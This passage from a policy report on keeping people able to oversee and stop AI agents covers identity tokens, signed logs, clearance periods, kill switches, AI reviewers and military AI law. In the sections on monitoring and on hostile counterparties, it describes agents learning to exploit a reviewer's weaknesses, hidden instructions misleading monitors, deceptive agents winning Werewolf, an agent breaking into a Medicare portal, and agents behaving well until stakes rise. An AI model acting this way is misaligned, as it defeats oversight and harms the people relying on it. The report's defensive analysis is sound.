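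Much of what could have saved the Tornado also depended on people acting before the encounter. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended testing each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and modifying the Tornado's equipment so that any failure would set off a cockpit warning. Either measure could have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault before the Patriot crew had to decide. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have a greater role in choosing targets, but they would still have needed a way to tell that the symbol on their screen was wrong.

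## What technical measures would keep people informed and able to intervene?

Even a well-trained supervisor can't do much if warnings don't arrive or stop commands don't reach the agent. Technical measures can help by giving people an understandable record of who acted and what happened, more time to respond, and a way to stop an agent. Most of these measures already work inside a single company. They are much harder to apply when an agent deals with someone else's agent, because the other side often has to adopt them too.

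| What people gain | Measure | Who has to adopt it | Main cost | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing who acted | Agent identities tied to a principal | Each company, plus an issuer that outsiders trust | Registration, less privacy | Inside companies, but with no general issuer |
| Knowing what happened | Signed logs that companies can join | Every company involved | Storage, exposed secrets | Single-company logs do, joint logs are mostly a proposal |
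| Understanding it | Structured messages and summaries | Each company, with shared terms between them | Design work, less flexible messages | Yes |
| Time | Delays, clearance periods, circuit breakers | Marketplaces, or a company for its own agents | Slower deals, needless pauses | In places, but not across marketplaces |
| Power to stop | Limits, revocation, shutdown | Each company, plus whoever accepts its agents' credentials | Engineering, interrupted work | Inside companies, less reliably between them |

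### Knowing who acted

To trace an agent's actions, a company first has to give the agent its own identity. It can register the agent in the system that manages employees' accounts and record who is responsible for it. The system then issues a token, a small signed file that the agent presents to other programs. Those programs check the token's signature, expiry date and permissions.

OAuth, a widely used standard for such tokens, already controls agents' access to tools over MCP. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider combining OAuth with other existing standards. One of these, SCIM, can create, update and revoke identities across several systems.

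Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity, because two copies of the same program can do different things. They also warn against letting agents use an account that several people share, since the log would show that the account was used to buy something but not who asked for the purchase.

Some payment networks already identify agents across companies. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made the purchase. On the open internet, nobody has the standing to issue identities to every agent. Reid and colleagues contrast this with website encryption, which became nearly universal after the organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. A commercial platform can vouch for its own agents but has little reason to vouch for one running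 on a stranger's laptop.

Identities are also of little use if one person can collect a thousand of them. In a Sybil attack, one party registers many identities and has them vouch for each other. This would have been easy on Moltbook, which had 88 accounts per owner. Tying every identity to a verified person would expose the attack, but it could also reveal that person to every shop their agent visits. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what such identification would mean for the people agents act for. A credential that proves one fact and hides the rest would partly address the privacy problem. For example, it could show that a buyer has enough money without revealing how much.

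Knowing an agent's identity isn't enough to decide whether to let it in, as Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity*. OpenAI's agent could have broken into the Medicare portal even with a valid identity, although Services Australia might then have known whom to call.

### Knowing what happened

When agents from three companies handle one purchase, each company can check only its own part. Fortune (2026) points out that settling a dispute may require all three parts, because someone has to establish that the agent acted for this customer and within the limits of the task. Reid and colleagues propose joining the companies' logs, which requires identities that every participant can check, a log that reveals tampering, and each company's signature on its own agents' records.

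People can detect tampering with a log if each entry includes a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprint calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The log's owner could hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints, so it also has to send the latest fingerprint to the other companies at regular intervals.

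The signature is a cryptographic mark that only the company can produce but anyone can check. It proves that the company vouched for the record, but the record may still be wrong. If the buyer's log shows an offer of $12,000 and the seller's shows $14,000, the signatures prove which company recorded which figure, but someone still has to find out which figure is right.

Even with a complete record, people sometimes can't identify a culprit. When shopping agents all switch to the same energy company, for example, each has acted reasonably and none has made a decisive mistake.

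Joint logs could also expose secrets, such as the most a buyer would pay. Companies could reduce this risk by exchanging only digital fingerprints of the log entries and revealing the entries if a dispute arises. AIUC-1, an industry standard for agents, already requires a company to log the full chain of its agents' actions. Joint logs are less settled. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable.

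### Understanding the record

A structured message has a labelled field for each fact, so people and programs can detect what is missing. In the flight-booking example, empty fields for the departure airport and cabin class would have made the booking agent stop and ask. The company could also log each message and what each agent inferred from it. Staff would then have seen that the booking agent had assumed the traveller was an executive leaving from head office.

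Companies can use the same label to mean different things. One may use "deadline" for the day goods leave the warehouse and another for the day they arrive. Reid and colleagues therefore want trading partners to agree on definitions, which people must negotiate before any agent can benefit.

For longer exchanges, a company can require a readable cover sheet listing the sender, the receiver, the goal and the delegated task. This would also help with latent messages, although the sheet may not match what the agent is doing. Other tools can search logs, group similar events and map which agents influenced which. A company can test whether the record is understandable by asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished job from it and measuring their accuracy and speed.

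### Gaining time

Delays give people more time to intervene. A transaction delay holds an agent's order for a set time before it takes effect. A clearance period begins after the agents have agreed and lets either principal cancel before the deal becomes final.

The right length for a clearance period depends on how quickly people respond. If a manager may take up to six hours to see a notice and another hour to understand it, decide and cancel, one day is long enough, unless the notice arrives on a Friday evening. Services Australia took 35.5 hours to open OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in, so a one-day period would have ended before anyone there read it.

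Marketplaces usually have to impose these delays, because a company that waits while its rivals don't may lose business. Sellers also have to hold stock for sales that may fall through. For a $20 item, the delay could easily cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

A company can set up circuit breakers for its own agents without anyone else's cooperation. It can cap how much an agent spends in an hour, how many actions it takes or how often it uses a tool. A spending cap limits the damage even when people are slow:

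**largest loss = spending cap per hour × hours until someone stops the agent**

An agent with a spending cap of $500 an hour can spend at most $4,000 if someone checks on it after eight hours. The cap doesn't limit other losses, such as a leaked customer list.

A marketplace could limit all its agents together, first by slowing them and then by pausing trading, as the futures exchange did in 2010. Reid and colleagues would keep some thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them, but this would make it harder for honest traders to plan for a pause. It is also unclear whether an operator that paused several marketplaces would be legally protected if the pause caused disruption.

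### Stopping an agent

An agent may exceed a limit that exists only in its instructions. In Stanford HAI's example, a payment card with a $500 limit would have declined the $900 iPhone purchase.

MACH Alliance, an association of business-software companies, describes an agent that negotiates with suppliers. The agent accepts offers within its mandate and holds all others for a person to review. A kill switch ends every live negotiation and cancels permission to pay for deals that haven't closed. An automatic test blocks a new version of the software if a private figure appears in an outgoing message. The test compares numerical values rather than text because the developers had found that the same figure was leaked as "9.168k" and in an unusual style of digits.

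Agents that delegate work to sub-agents need further controls. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each sub-agent only the authority its task requires. They also recommend that a shutdown command pass from an agent to all its sub-agents, which can otherwise keep running after the agent has stopped. As a backup, each sub-agent can have an expiry time.

Cancelling an agent's token works immediately only if the program that receives the token checks with the issuer that it is still valid. This check adds a message to every request. If the program checks only the expiry date, an agent with a one-hour token can keep acting for up to an hour after its owner cancels it. Five-minute tokens reduce this delay to at most five minutes but need twelve times as many renewals. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security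 guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover issuing, checking and revoking tokens.

### The purchase that exceeded its limit

These measures would have taken effect at different points in Reid and colleagues' purchasing example, in which a manager cut an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. We assume a final price of $14,000, since the example doesn't give one.

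| Step | What went wrong | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The manager sets a $20,000 limit. | The figure is a mistake. | A second person who checks large limits |
| 2. The agent checks its authority and starts negotiating. | It never checks again. | A token that expires daily and makes the agent fetch its limit again |
| 3. The manager lowers the limit to $10,000. | The change stays in the access system. | An automatic update to every running agent |
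| 4. The agents settle on $14,000. | No person sees the terms. | A summary of the terms for both principals |
| 5. The buyer's agent commits to the deal. | It relies on the old limit. | A fresh check of the limit, which blocks the deal |
| 6. The deal closes. | The buyer can't undo it alone. | A clearance period in which the manager can cancel |
| 7. The companies dispute the deal. | They may disagree about what happened. | Signed logs that show when the limit changed |

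The fresh check at step 5 is the best of these. The buyer's company can add it on its own, it takes a fraction of a second, and it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. The summary and the clearance period work only if the manager reads a notice in time.

Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for confirmation before committing. This would probably have worked too, since the manager already knew the right limit. But a busy manager might approve by habit, and a rule requiring confirmation only above $15,000 would have let this deal through.

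An agent identity would have made no difference, because both companies knew whose agent it was. A circuit breaker probably wouldn't have helped either, since a single purchase of server hardware looks normal.

The seller could have refused the deal if it had been able to check whether the buyer's agent was authorized to pay the price. But a token that contained the agent's spending limit would have shown the seller's agent how much it could charge. A safer system would confirm only whether the buyer's agent may pay the agreed price. It would also have to refuse repeated queries, or the seller could find the limit by trying one price after another.

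### Patterns across many companies

A company can check every action of its own agents and still miss a problem that is spread across the market. Suppose 200 companies each see one kind of odd request on 5% of days. On a normal day, about ten companies will see one. If 40 see one on the same day, that is almost ten standard deviations above the average, assuming the companies' odd days are normally unrelated. Something is probably spreading between their agents. But each of the 40 companies normally sees such a request about once every three weeks, so none has much reason to investigate.

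Population monitoring combines reports from many companies to find patterns across their agents. A marketplace could look for prices that rise together, customers who all switch at once, or the same hidden instruction in many messages. It could then slow or suspend the agents involved. Matching price rises can have an innocent cause, such as higher fuel costs, so a person should look at the evidence before accusing anyone.

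Some companies already pool information in this way. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data, according to Reid and colleagues. The banks all wanted to catch fraud, but sellers whose agents keep prices high have no incentive to expose it when they collude. Reid and colleagues argue that a marketplace would have to make monitoring compulsory for these sellers. The marketplace should also keep each seller's data from the others, since sharing it could make collusion easier.

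On the open internet, no operator can see all the agents or require their owners to report anything. Volunteers could pool what they know, but methods for drawing conclusions from this partial data are at an early stage.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) argues that people can't review systems' decisions one by one when a single fraud detector may assess millions of transactions an hour. Its author, Emre Kazim, co-founded the AI governance company Holistic AI, so he has a business interest in that conclusion. But the arithmetic supports him, since the invented organisation whose agents take 12,000 actions an hour would need 100 people to check them all.

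Suppose that 12 of those actions are harmful, and that an AI reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

**12 × 0.9 + 11,988 × 0.01 ≈ 131 flags an hour**

Reviewing an hour's 131 flags at 30 seconds each would take about 65 minutes, so the job would need slightly more than one person instead of 100. But only about 11 of those flags would be real, and a reviewer who sees so many false alarms may start dismissing flags. About one harmful action an hour would also go unnoticed.

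A good flag gives the person enough information to judge it quickly, including the action, the rule it may have broken, the supporting log entries and any similar cases. The AI reviewer can also hold the action until the person decides, which is much more useful than a report afterwards when the action is irreversible.

One objection is that someone then has to check the reviewer. Kazim replies that the reviewer should be separate from the system it monitors, that people should set its rules, and that its actions should be logged and reversible. This separation is hard to achieve because different models can make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, both will miss only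 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 10% when they miss the same actions.

Hidden instructions could also mislead an AI reviewer, because it reads text that an agent or an attacker wrote. If developers train agents to get good marks from the reviewer, the agents may learn to exploit its weaknesses instead of behaving better. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

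People can test a reviewer without repeating its work, so they don't need an endless chain of reviewers. They can plant 100 actions they know to be harmful and count how many the reviewer catches. If it catches 90, its true rate for actions of that kind is probably between about 83% and 94%. The test can't measure how well the reviewer would catch kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, includes validating and securing the monitors themselves among its ten practices.

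### The state of the standards

Many of the technical pieces for agent identity exist, but the guidance on combining them is unfinished. NIST noted in August 2026 that many of the problems with agent identities had existed in ordinary identity systems for decades. Its February draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November conference session whose description still called NIST's demonstration project "planned". The project would initially cover agents inside businesses and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest to control.

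In the meantime, NIST also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. The same month, NIST and two US security agencies released the ten practices, which are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. They include strict limits on network access, rapid shutdown and regular drills. They also call for coordination with affected outsiders, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims exposed. The practices are voluntary, so an organisation in the position of Services Australia couldn't count on an earlier warning.

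Other groups are working on the same problems. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) offers industry guidance, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, discussed agent identity, delegation and traceability at its meeting in San Francisco. Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026) reports that Nvidia has a commercial product that controls agents' identity and authority while they run, with optional hardware monitoring.

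With so much separate work under way, suppliers may end up with systems that can't check each other's agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members develop identity standards, told NIST that the systems agents rely on were still maturing. The US government has no unified way to identify agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

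### When the other side is hostile

Measures that need a counterparty's cooperation fail when the counterparty is an enemy or a criminal.

| Measure | What a hostile counterparty can do | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Refuse to register, or steal a real agent's credentials | Turning away agents without valid credentials |
| Joint logs | Withhold records or invent them | One's own logs |
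| Readable messages | Lie, or hide instructions in the text | Treating every message as untrusted |
| Delays and clearance periods | Ignore them | Delaying one's own payments |
| Circuit breakers | Stay below the limit, or trigger a pause on purpose | Caps on one's own agents |
| Shutdown | Keep its own agents running | Stopping one's own agents |

Watching how an agent behaves is a poor substitute for knowing who controls it. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to find a hidden enemy. AI agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although skilled human players win about equally often on either side. A hostile agent can also behave well for months and cheat when the stakes are highest.

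Crime inside a marketplace is easier to deal with than war because an operator controls the marketplace. The operator can hold a payment during a clearance period, trace the accounts and ban their owner without the thief's cooperation. No operator has that control over two armies, so a country that delays its own weapons gains time to check a warning but may give the enemy time to strike.

Attackers may also target the controls. Someone who took over a company's shutdown system could stop all its defensive agents at once, so the company has to protect that system at least as well as it protects the agents.

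## What do laws and international agreements require?

A law or treaty that binds both sides can keep a cautious company or country from losing out to a faster rival, but few such rules exist yet. The European Union passed a law requiring human oversight of some civilian AI, but postponed the requirement. The US military has a policy that its own leaders can rewrite. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or with cyberattacks by AI agents.

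| Rule | Whom it binds | What a person must be able to do | What it leaves out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI | Understand, override and stop the system | Military use and most ordinary agents | Applies from December 2027 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Cyber capabilities and software that isn't a weapon | In force, with an update ordered |
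| Senate committee's draft defence bill | The Defense Department | Supervise, intervene and take manual control | AI that selects targets for nuclear weapons | Not law |
| Geneva instrument on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Drafting planned for 2027 and 2028 |
| US-China nuclear statement | Both governments, as a political promise | Make the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI that warns or advises | Not legally binding |

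### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely, for instance with a stop button. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

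Article 14 clearly covers three of the four conditions of oversight (information, understanding and power), but it doesn't set a minimum time to react. A regulator could argue that a stop button isn't effective if the damage happens before anyone can press it, but the wording is open to dispute. The article generally puts people on the loop. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this requirement for some police and border work.

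The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the police force's use can still fall under the Act.

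Article 14 describes people overseeing one system, not several interacting agents. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before agents built on language models were in common use. An agent can count as an AI system, but the article applies only if the agent's use makes it high-risk. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the flight-booking agents or the agents in Project Deal, so their principals would have to rely on contract law.

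Suppose an employer's agent screens job applicants, and some applicants send agents to answer its questions. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the employer must have someone who can understand and stop its own agent. That person has no right to see the applicants' instructions to their agents, and Article 14 does not require anyone to be able to follow the whole exchange. The Act does require component suppliers to share technical information with the provider of a high-risk system. This helps when one company combines several agents into a product, but not when the agents belong to separate parties, as they do here.

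### Directive 3000.09 and its central phrase

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons binds the whole Defense Department. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy's three levels of autonomy determine how much review a weapon gets.

The directive doesn't define this phrase. Just Security notes that in 2016 US diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea needs less human attention than a drone searching a town. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

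The U.S. Department of Defense also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. An operator could then decide what a drone should do when its target has moved, but not if the drone has lost its communications link.

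Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need this review if they target objects such as missiles rather than people. In urgent cases, the deputy defense secretary can waive the review. The defense law for 2026 includes a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to LawAI, a research institute.

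The Pentagon's directive sets conditions for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but does not ban them. When the current version was issued in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A Pentagon official later said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the 2023 text does not require this.

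The text also excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and the department saw no need to add them.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the aim is to keep up with AI's changing capabilities while respecting the chain of command. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive is publicly known, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 text. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, and some of the new policy may never become public.

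Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, concerned that a rapid update could shorten testing or make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment over force.

The memorandum does require all AI that national-security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. This definition covers information and power, but again not time. The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. The dispute with Anthropic explains why the Pentagon would want this rule, but under it a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the system off without the government's agreement.

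### What Congress may require

The Pentagon can change its directive without asking Congress. The advocacy group ARI (2026) objected to this in a letter to the two congressional committees that write the annual defence bill. It asked them to require meaningful human oversight of any AI involved in lethal force.

The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 bill goes part of the way. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds what the phrase should involve:

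- **Intervention.** Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails.
- **Monitoring data.** The people controlling the system must receive enough data to follow what it is doing.
- **Records.** The system must keep the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- **Incidents.** The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
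- **Nuclear launch.** AI may not make a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records would be especially useful when software proposes a long list of targets and an officer approves it with one click, because an investigator could find out why a building was on the list. Near misses matter because harmful accidents are rare. In 2003, for example, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which killed nobody but revealed the same kind of fault that killed other pilots.

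The draft also requires designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly promoted this principle. Responsibility is a weaker guarantee than control. The Patriot crew in Kuwait, for example, was responsible for its missile but lacked the information to use it well.

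The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It would assign much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. But it would write the existing reviews by senior officials into law, so a future defense secretary couldn't abolish them alone.

The House version of the bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force, including software for planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover systems such as Maven, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out because it applies only to weapons.

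The full House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text negotiated from the two versions. Either committee's proposals will bind the Pentagon only if they survived those negotiations and the agreed bill becomes law, which requires votes in both chambers and normally the President's signature. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the House copy of the agreed text, also includes sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Congress is therefore promoting these weapons while considering limits on them.

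### How "negotiate" became "elaborate" in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Countries met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reconstructs how the proposal changed after that.

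| Time | Proposed wording | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported this |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Every key term had an alternative |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly restate existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
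| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | It no longer had to be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Its legal force was left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Under the final wording, a group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the member states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol.

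Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls the result a defeat and writes that it gives Russia and the United States a veto over any move towards binding rules. But the consensus rule had already given them that veto, and they would have kept it even if the mandate had said "negotiate". The verb may also matter less than it seems, since the UN's 2024 convention against cybercrime came out of a Russian-sponsored mandate to "elaborate" a convention. The greater loss was the commitment to a protocol and to prohibitions, because the experts can now meet their 2028 deadline with a non-binding document.

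Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. He has a point, since the experts now have a deadline for producing a text. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### The argument over binding rules

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. Supporters mainly argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, not for machines that choose targets. The Red Cross wants new rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over force, and campaigners want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

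Russia replied that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The White House memorandum says AI can make strikes more precise and so reduce harm to civilians, and complains that US competitors already use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. These views may also help explain the US position, since a government that holds both will expect a treaty to restrain mainly the countries that obey it.

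Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, people who plan or decide on an attack must cancel it if they learn that the target isn't military. The United States hasn't ratified that protocol, but it accepts much of this law as custom. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a duty to cancel is little use if nobody can contact the weapon. No general rule requires an autonomous weapon to stay in contact with a person or limits how long it may search for targets without that contact. On this point their case is stronger, because a state could follow the present rules in good faith and still build a weapon that no one can call back.

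The supporters could also avoid needing Russia's consent by writing a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the countries most able to build such weapons.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

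In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their countries' first joint statement on the subject. The statement is a political promise, with no inspections or penalties. It covers only the decision itself, so either country could let AI assess warnings or draft options without breaking the promise.

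The US side of this promise has since become less clear on paper. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security came with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds the earlier one "and associated guidance", and its public text has no similar ban. This doesn't mean the United States plans to automate launches. The defence law for 2025 states, as policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate committee's draft would make the ban categorical.

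The draft wouldn't stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning that in a separate bill.

### Hotlines, rules of the road and accident reports

Rivals who can't agree to limit a weapon may still agree on ways to avoid misunderstandings about it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) distinguish these confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation, from arms control, which sets limits and reductions. They accept that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology.

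The Cold War offers a precedent for each of the main proposals.

| Measure | Precedent | Possible version for autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A direct link between Washington and Moscow, 1963 | A line between the officers who can halt each side's autonomous forces |
| Agreed behaviour | A US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | Minimum distances and recognisable signals for uncrewed craft |
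| Incident notification | A US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | A prompt warning that a machine has acted without orders |

A hotline works only as fast as people can talk, and only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. In the invented clash between patrol boats, a hotline could help the governments end the fighting but would be too slow to prevent it.

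Agreed behaviour works sooner because engineers can build it into the boats. If both sides' boats had kept 500 metres apart and held fire after a single flash, the flare in the same example might not have started anything. Each navy can also see whether the other's boats keep their distance. But a commander who expects the other side's boats to hold fire could exploit the rule to shoot first.

When a government notifies others that its drone attacked because of a malfunction, the message is hard to trust, since a government that attacked on purpose would say the same thing. The message is more believable if the government also withdraws its other drones and shares part of the failed machine's log. Governments would benefit from agreeing in advance on what to share, since few officials would want to decide that during a crisis.

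### Why software is hard to verify

Arms control usually depends on something inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned a class of nuclear missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart without opening the missiles by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

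Nobody has an equivalent detector for autonomy. Two drones with identical hardware can run different software, so that only one waits for an operator's approval. A state could show inspectors the version that requires approval and install the other an hour after they leave. A digital fingerprint of the software could reveal the change, but only if inspectors could return to check the drone and trust the fingerprint it reported.

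Even full access to the software might not be enough. Researchers study a neural network's internal calculations to try to work out how it reaches its outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Full access would also reveal how to defeat the weapon, so few armed forces would grant it.

They add that private companies lead the development of AI, that it needs less distinctive infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and that it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Nuclear verification took decades to build and is in decline. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

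These obstacles are greatest for promises about what software can do. States can more easily check where armed craft go, how many there are and how close they come to other ships. The first useful agreements are therefore likely to concern behaviour, and to let each side decide how much its machines do alone as long as they follow the rules.

### The gap for autonomous cyber operations

Agreements on visible behaviour don't help much with cyber operations, because governments conduct them in secret. The written rules on human oversight mostly don't cover these operations either. Article 14 excludes military and national-security systems, Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities, and the Geneva talks concern weapons that use physical force.

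US computer-crime law generally forbids private companies from breaking into an attacker's machines, whether a person or an AI agent does it. States accept that international law covers their conduct online, and UN members have endorsed voluntary norms against damaging one another's critical infrastructure. In 2024, UN members also set up a directory of official contacts for cyber incidents. The directory could help states find the right person faster after an automated attack, provided that the contacts check their messages often, which Services Australia did not do with its inbox.

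The White House memorandum's requirement that AI be controllable should also cover the cyber agents of US national-security agencies. Horowitz may have been right in 2023 that separate policies were enough, but outsiders can't judge because many rules for US cyber operations are secret. No public US rule or international agreement, however, requires that a person approve an automated counterattack or be able to call it off. Two governments could let their defensive systems strike back at each other through a hospital's server without breaking any rule written specifically about human oversight.

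A national rule could close part of this gap without a treaty. It could let defensive agents block traffic and isolate machines on their own networks, but require a named official to authorise any action on a foreign network. The official would need evidence of who owned the target and a tested way to stop the operation. A rival couldn't verify that the official had made the decision, but the rule would still protect the country that adopted it from starting a conflict by mistake.
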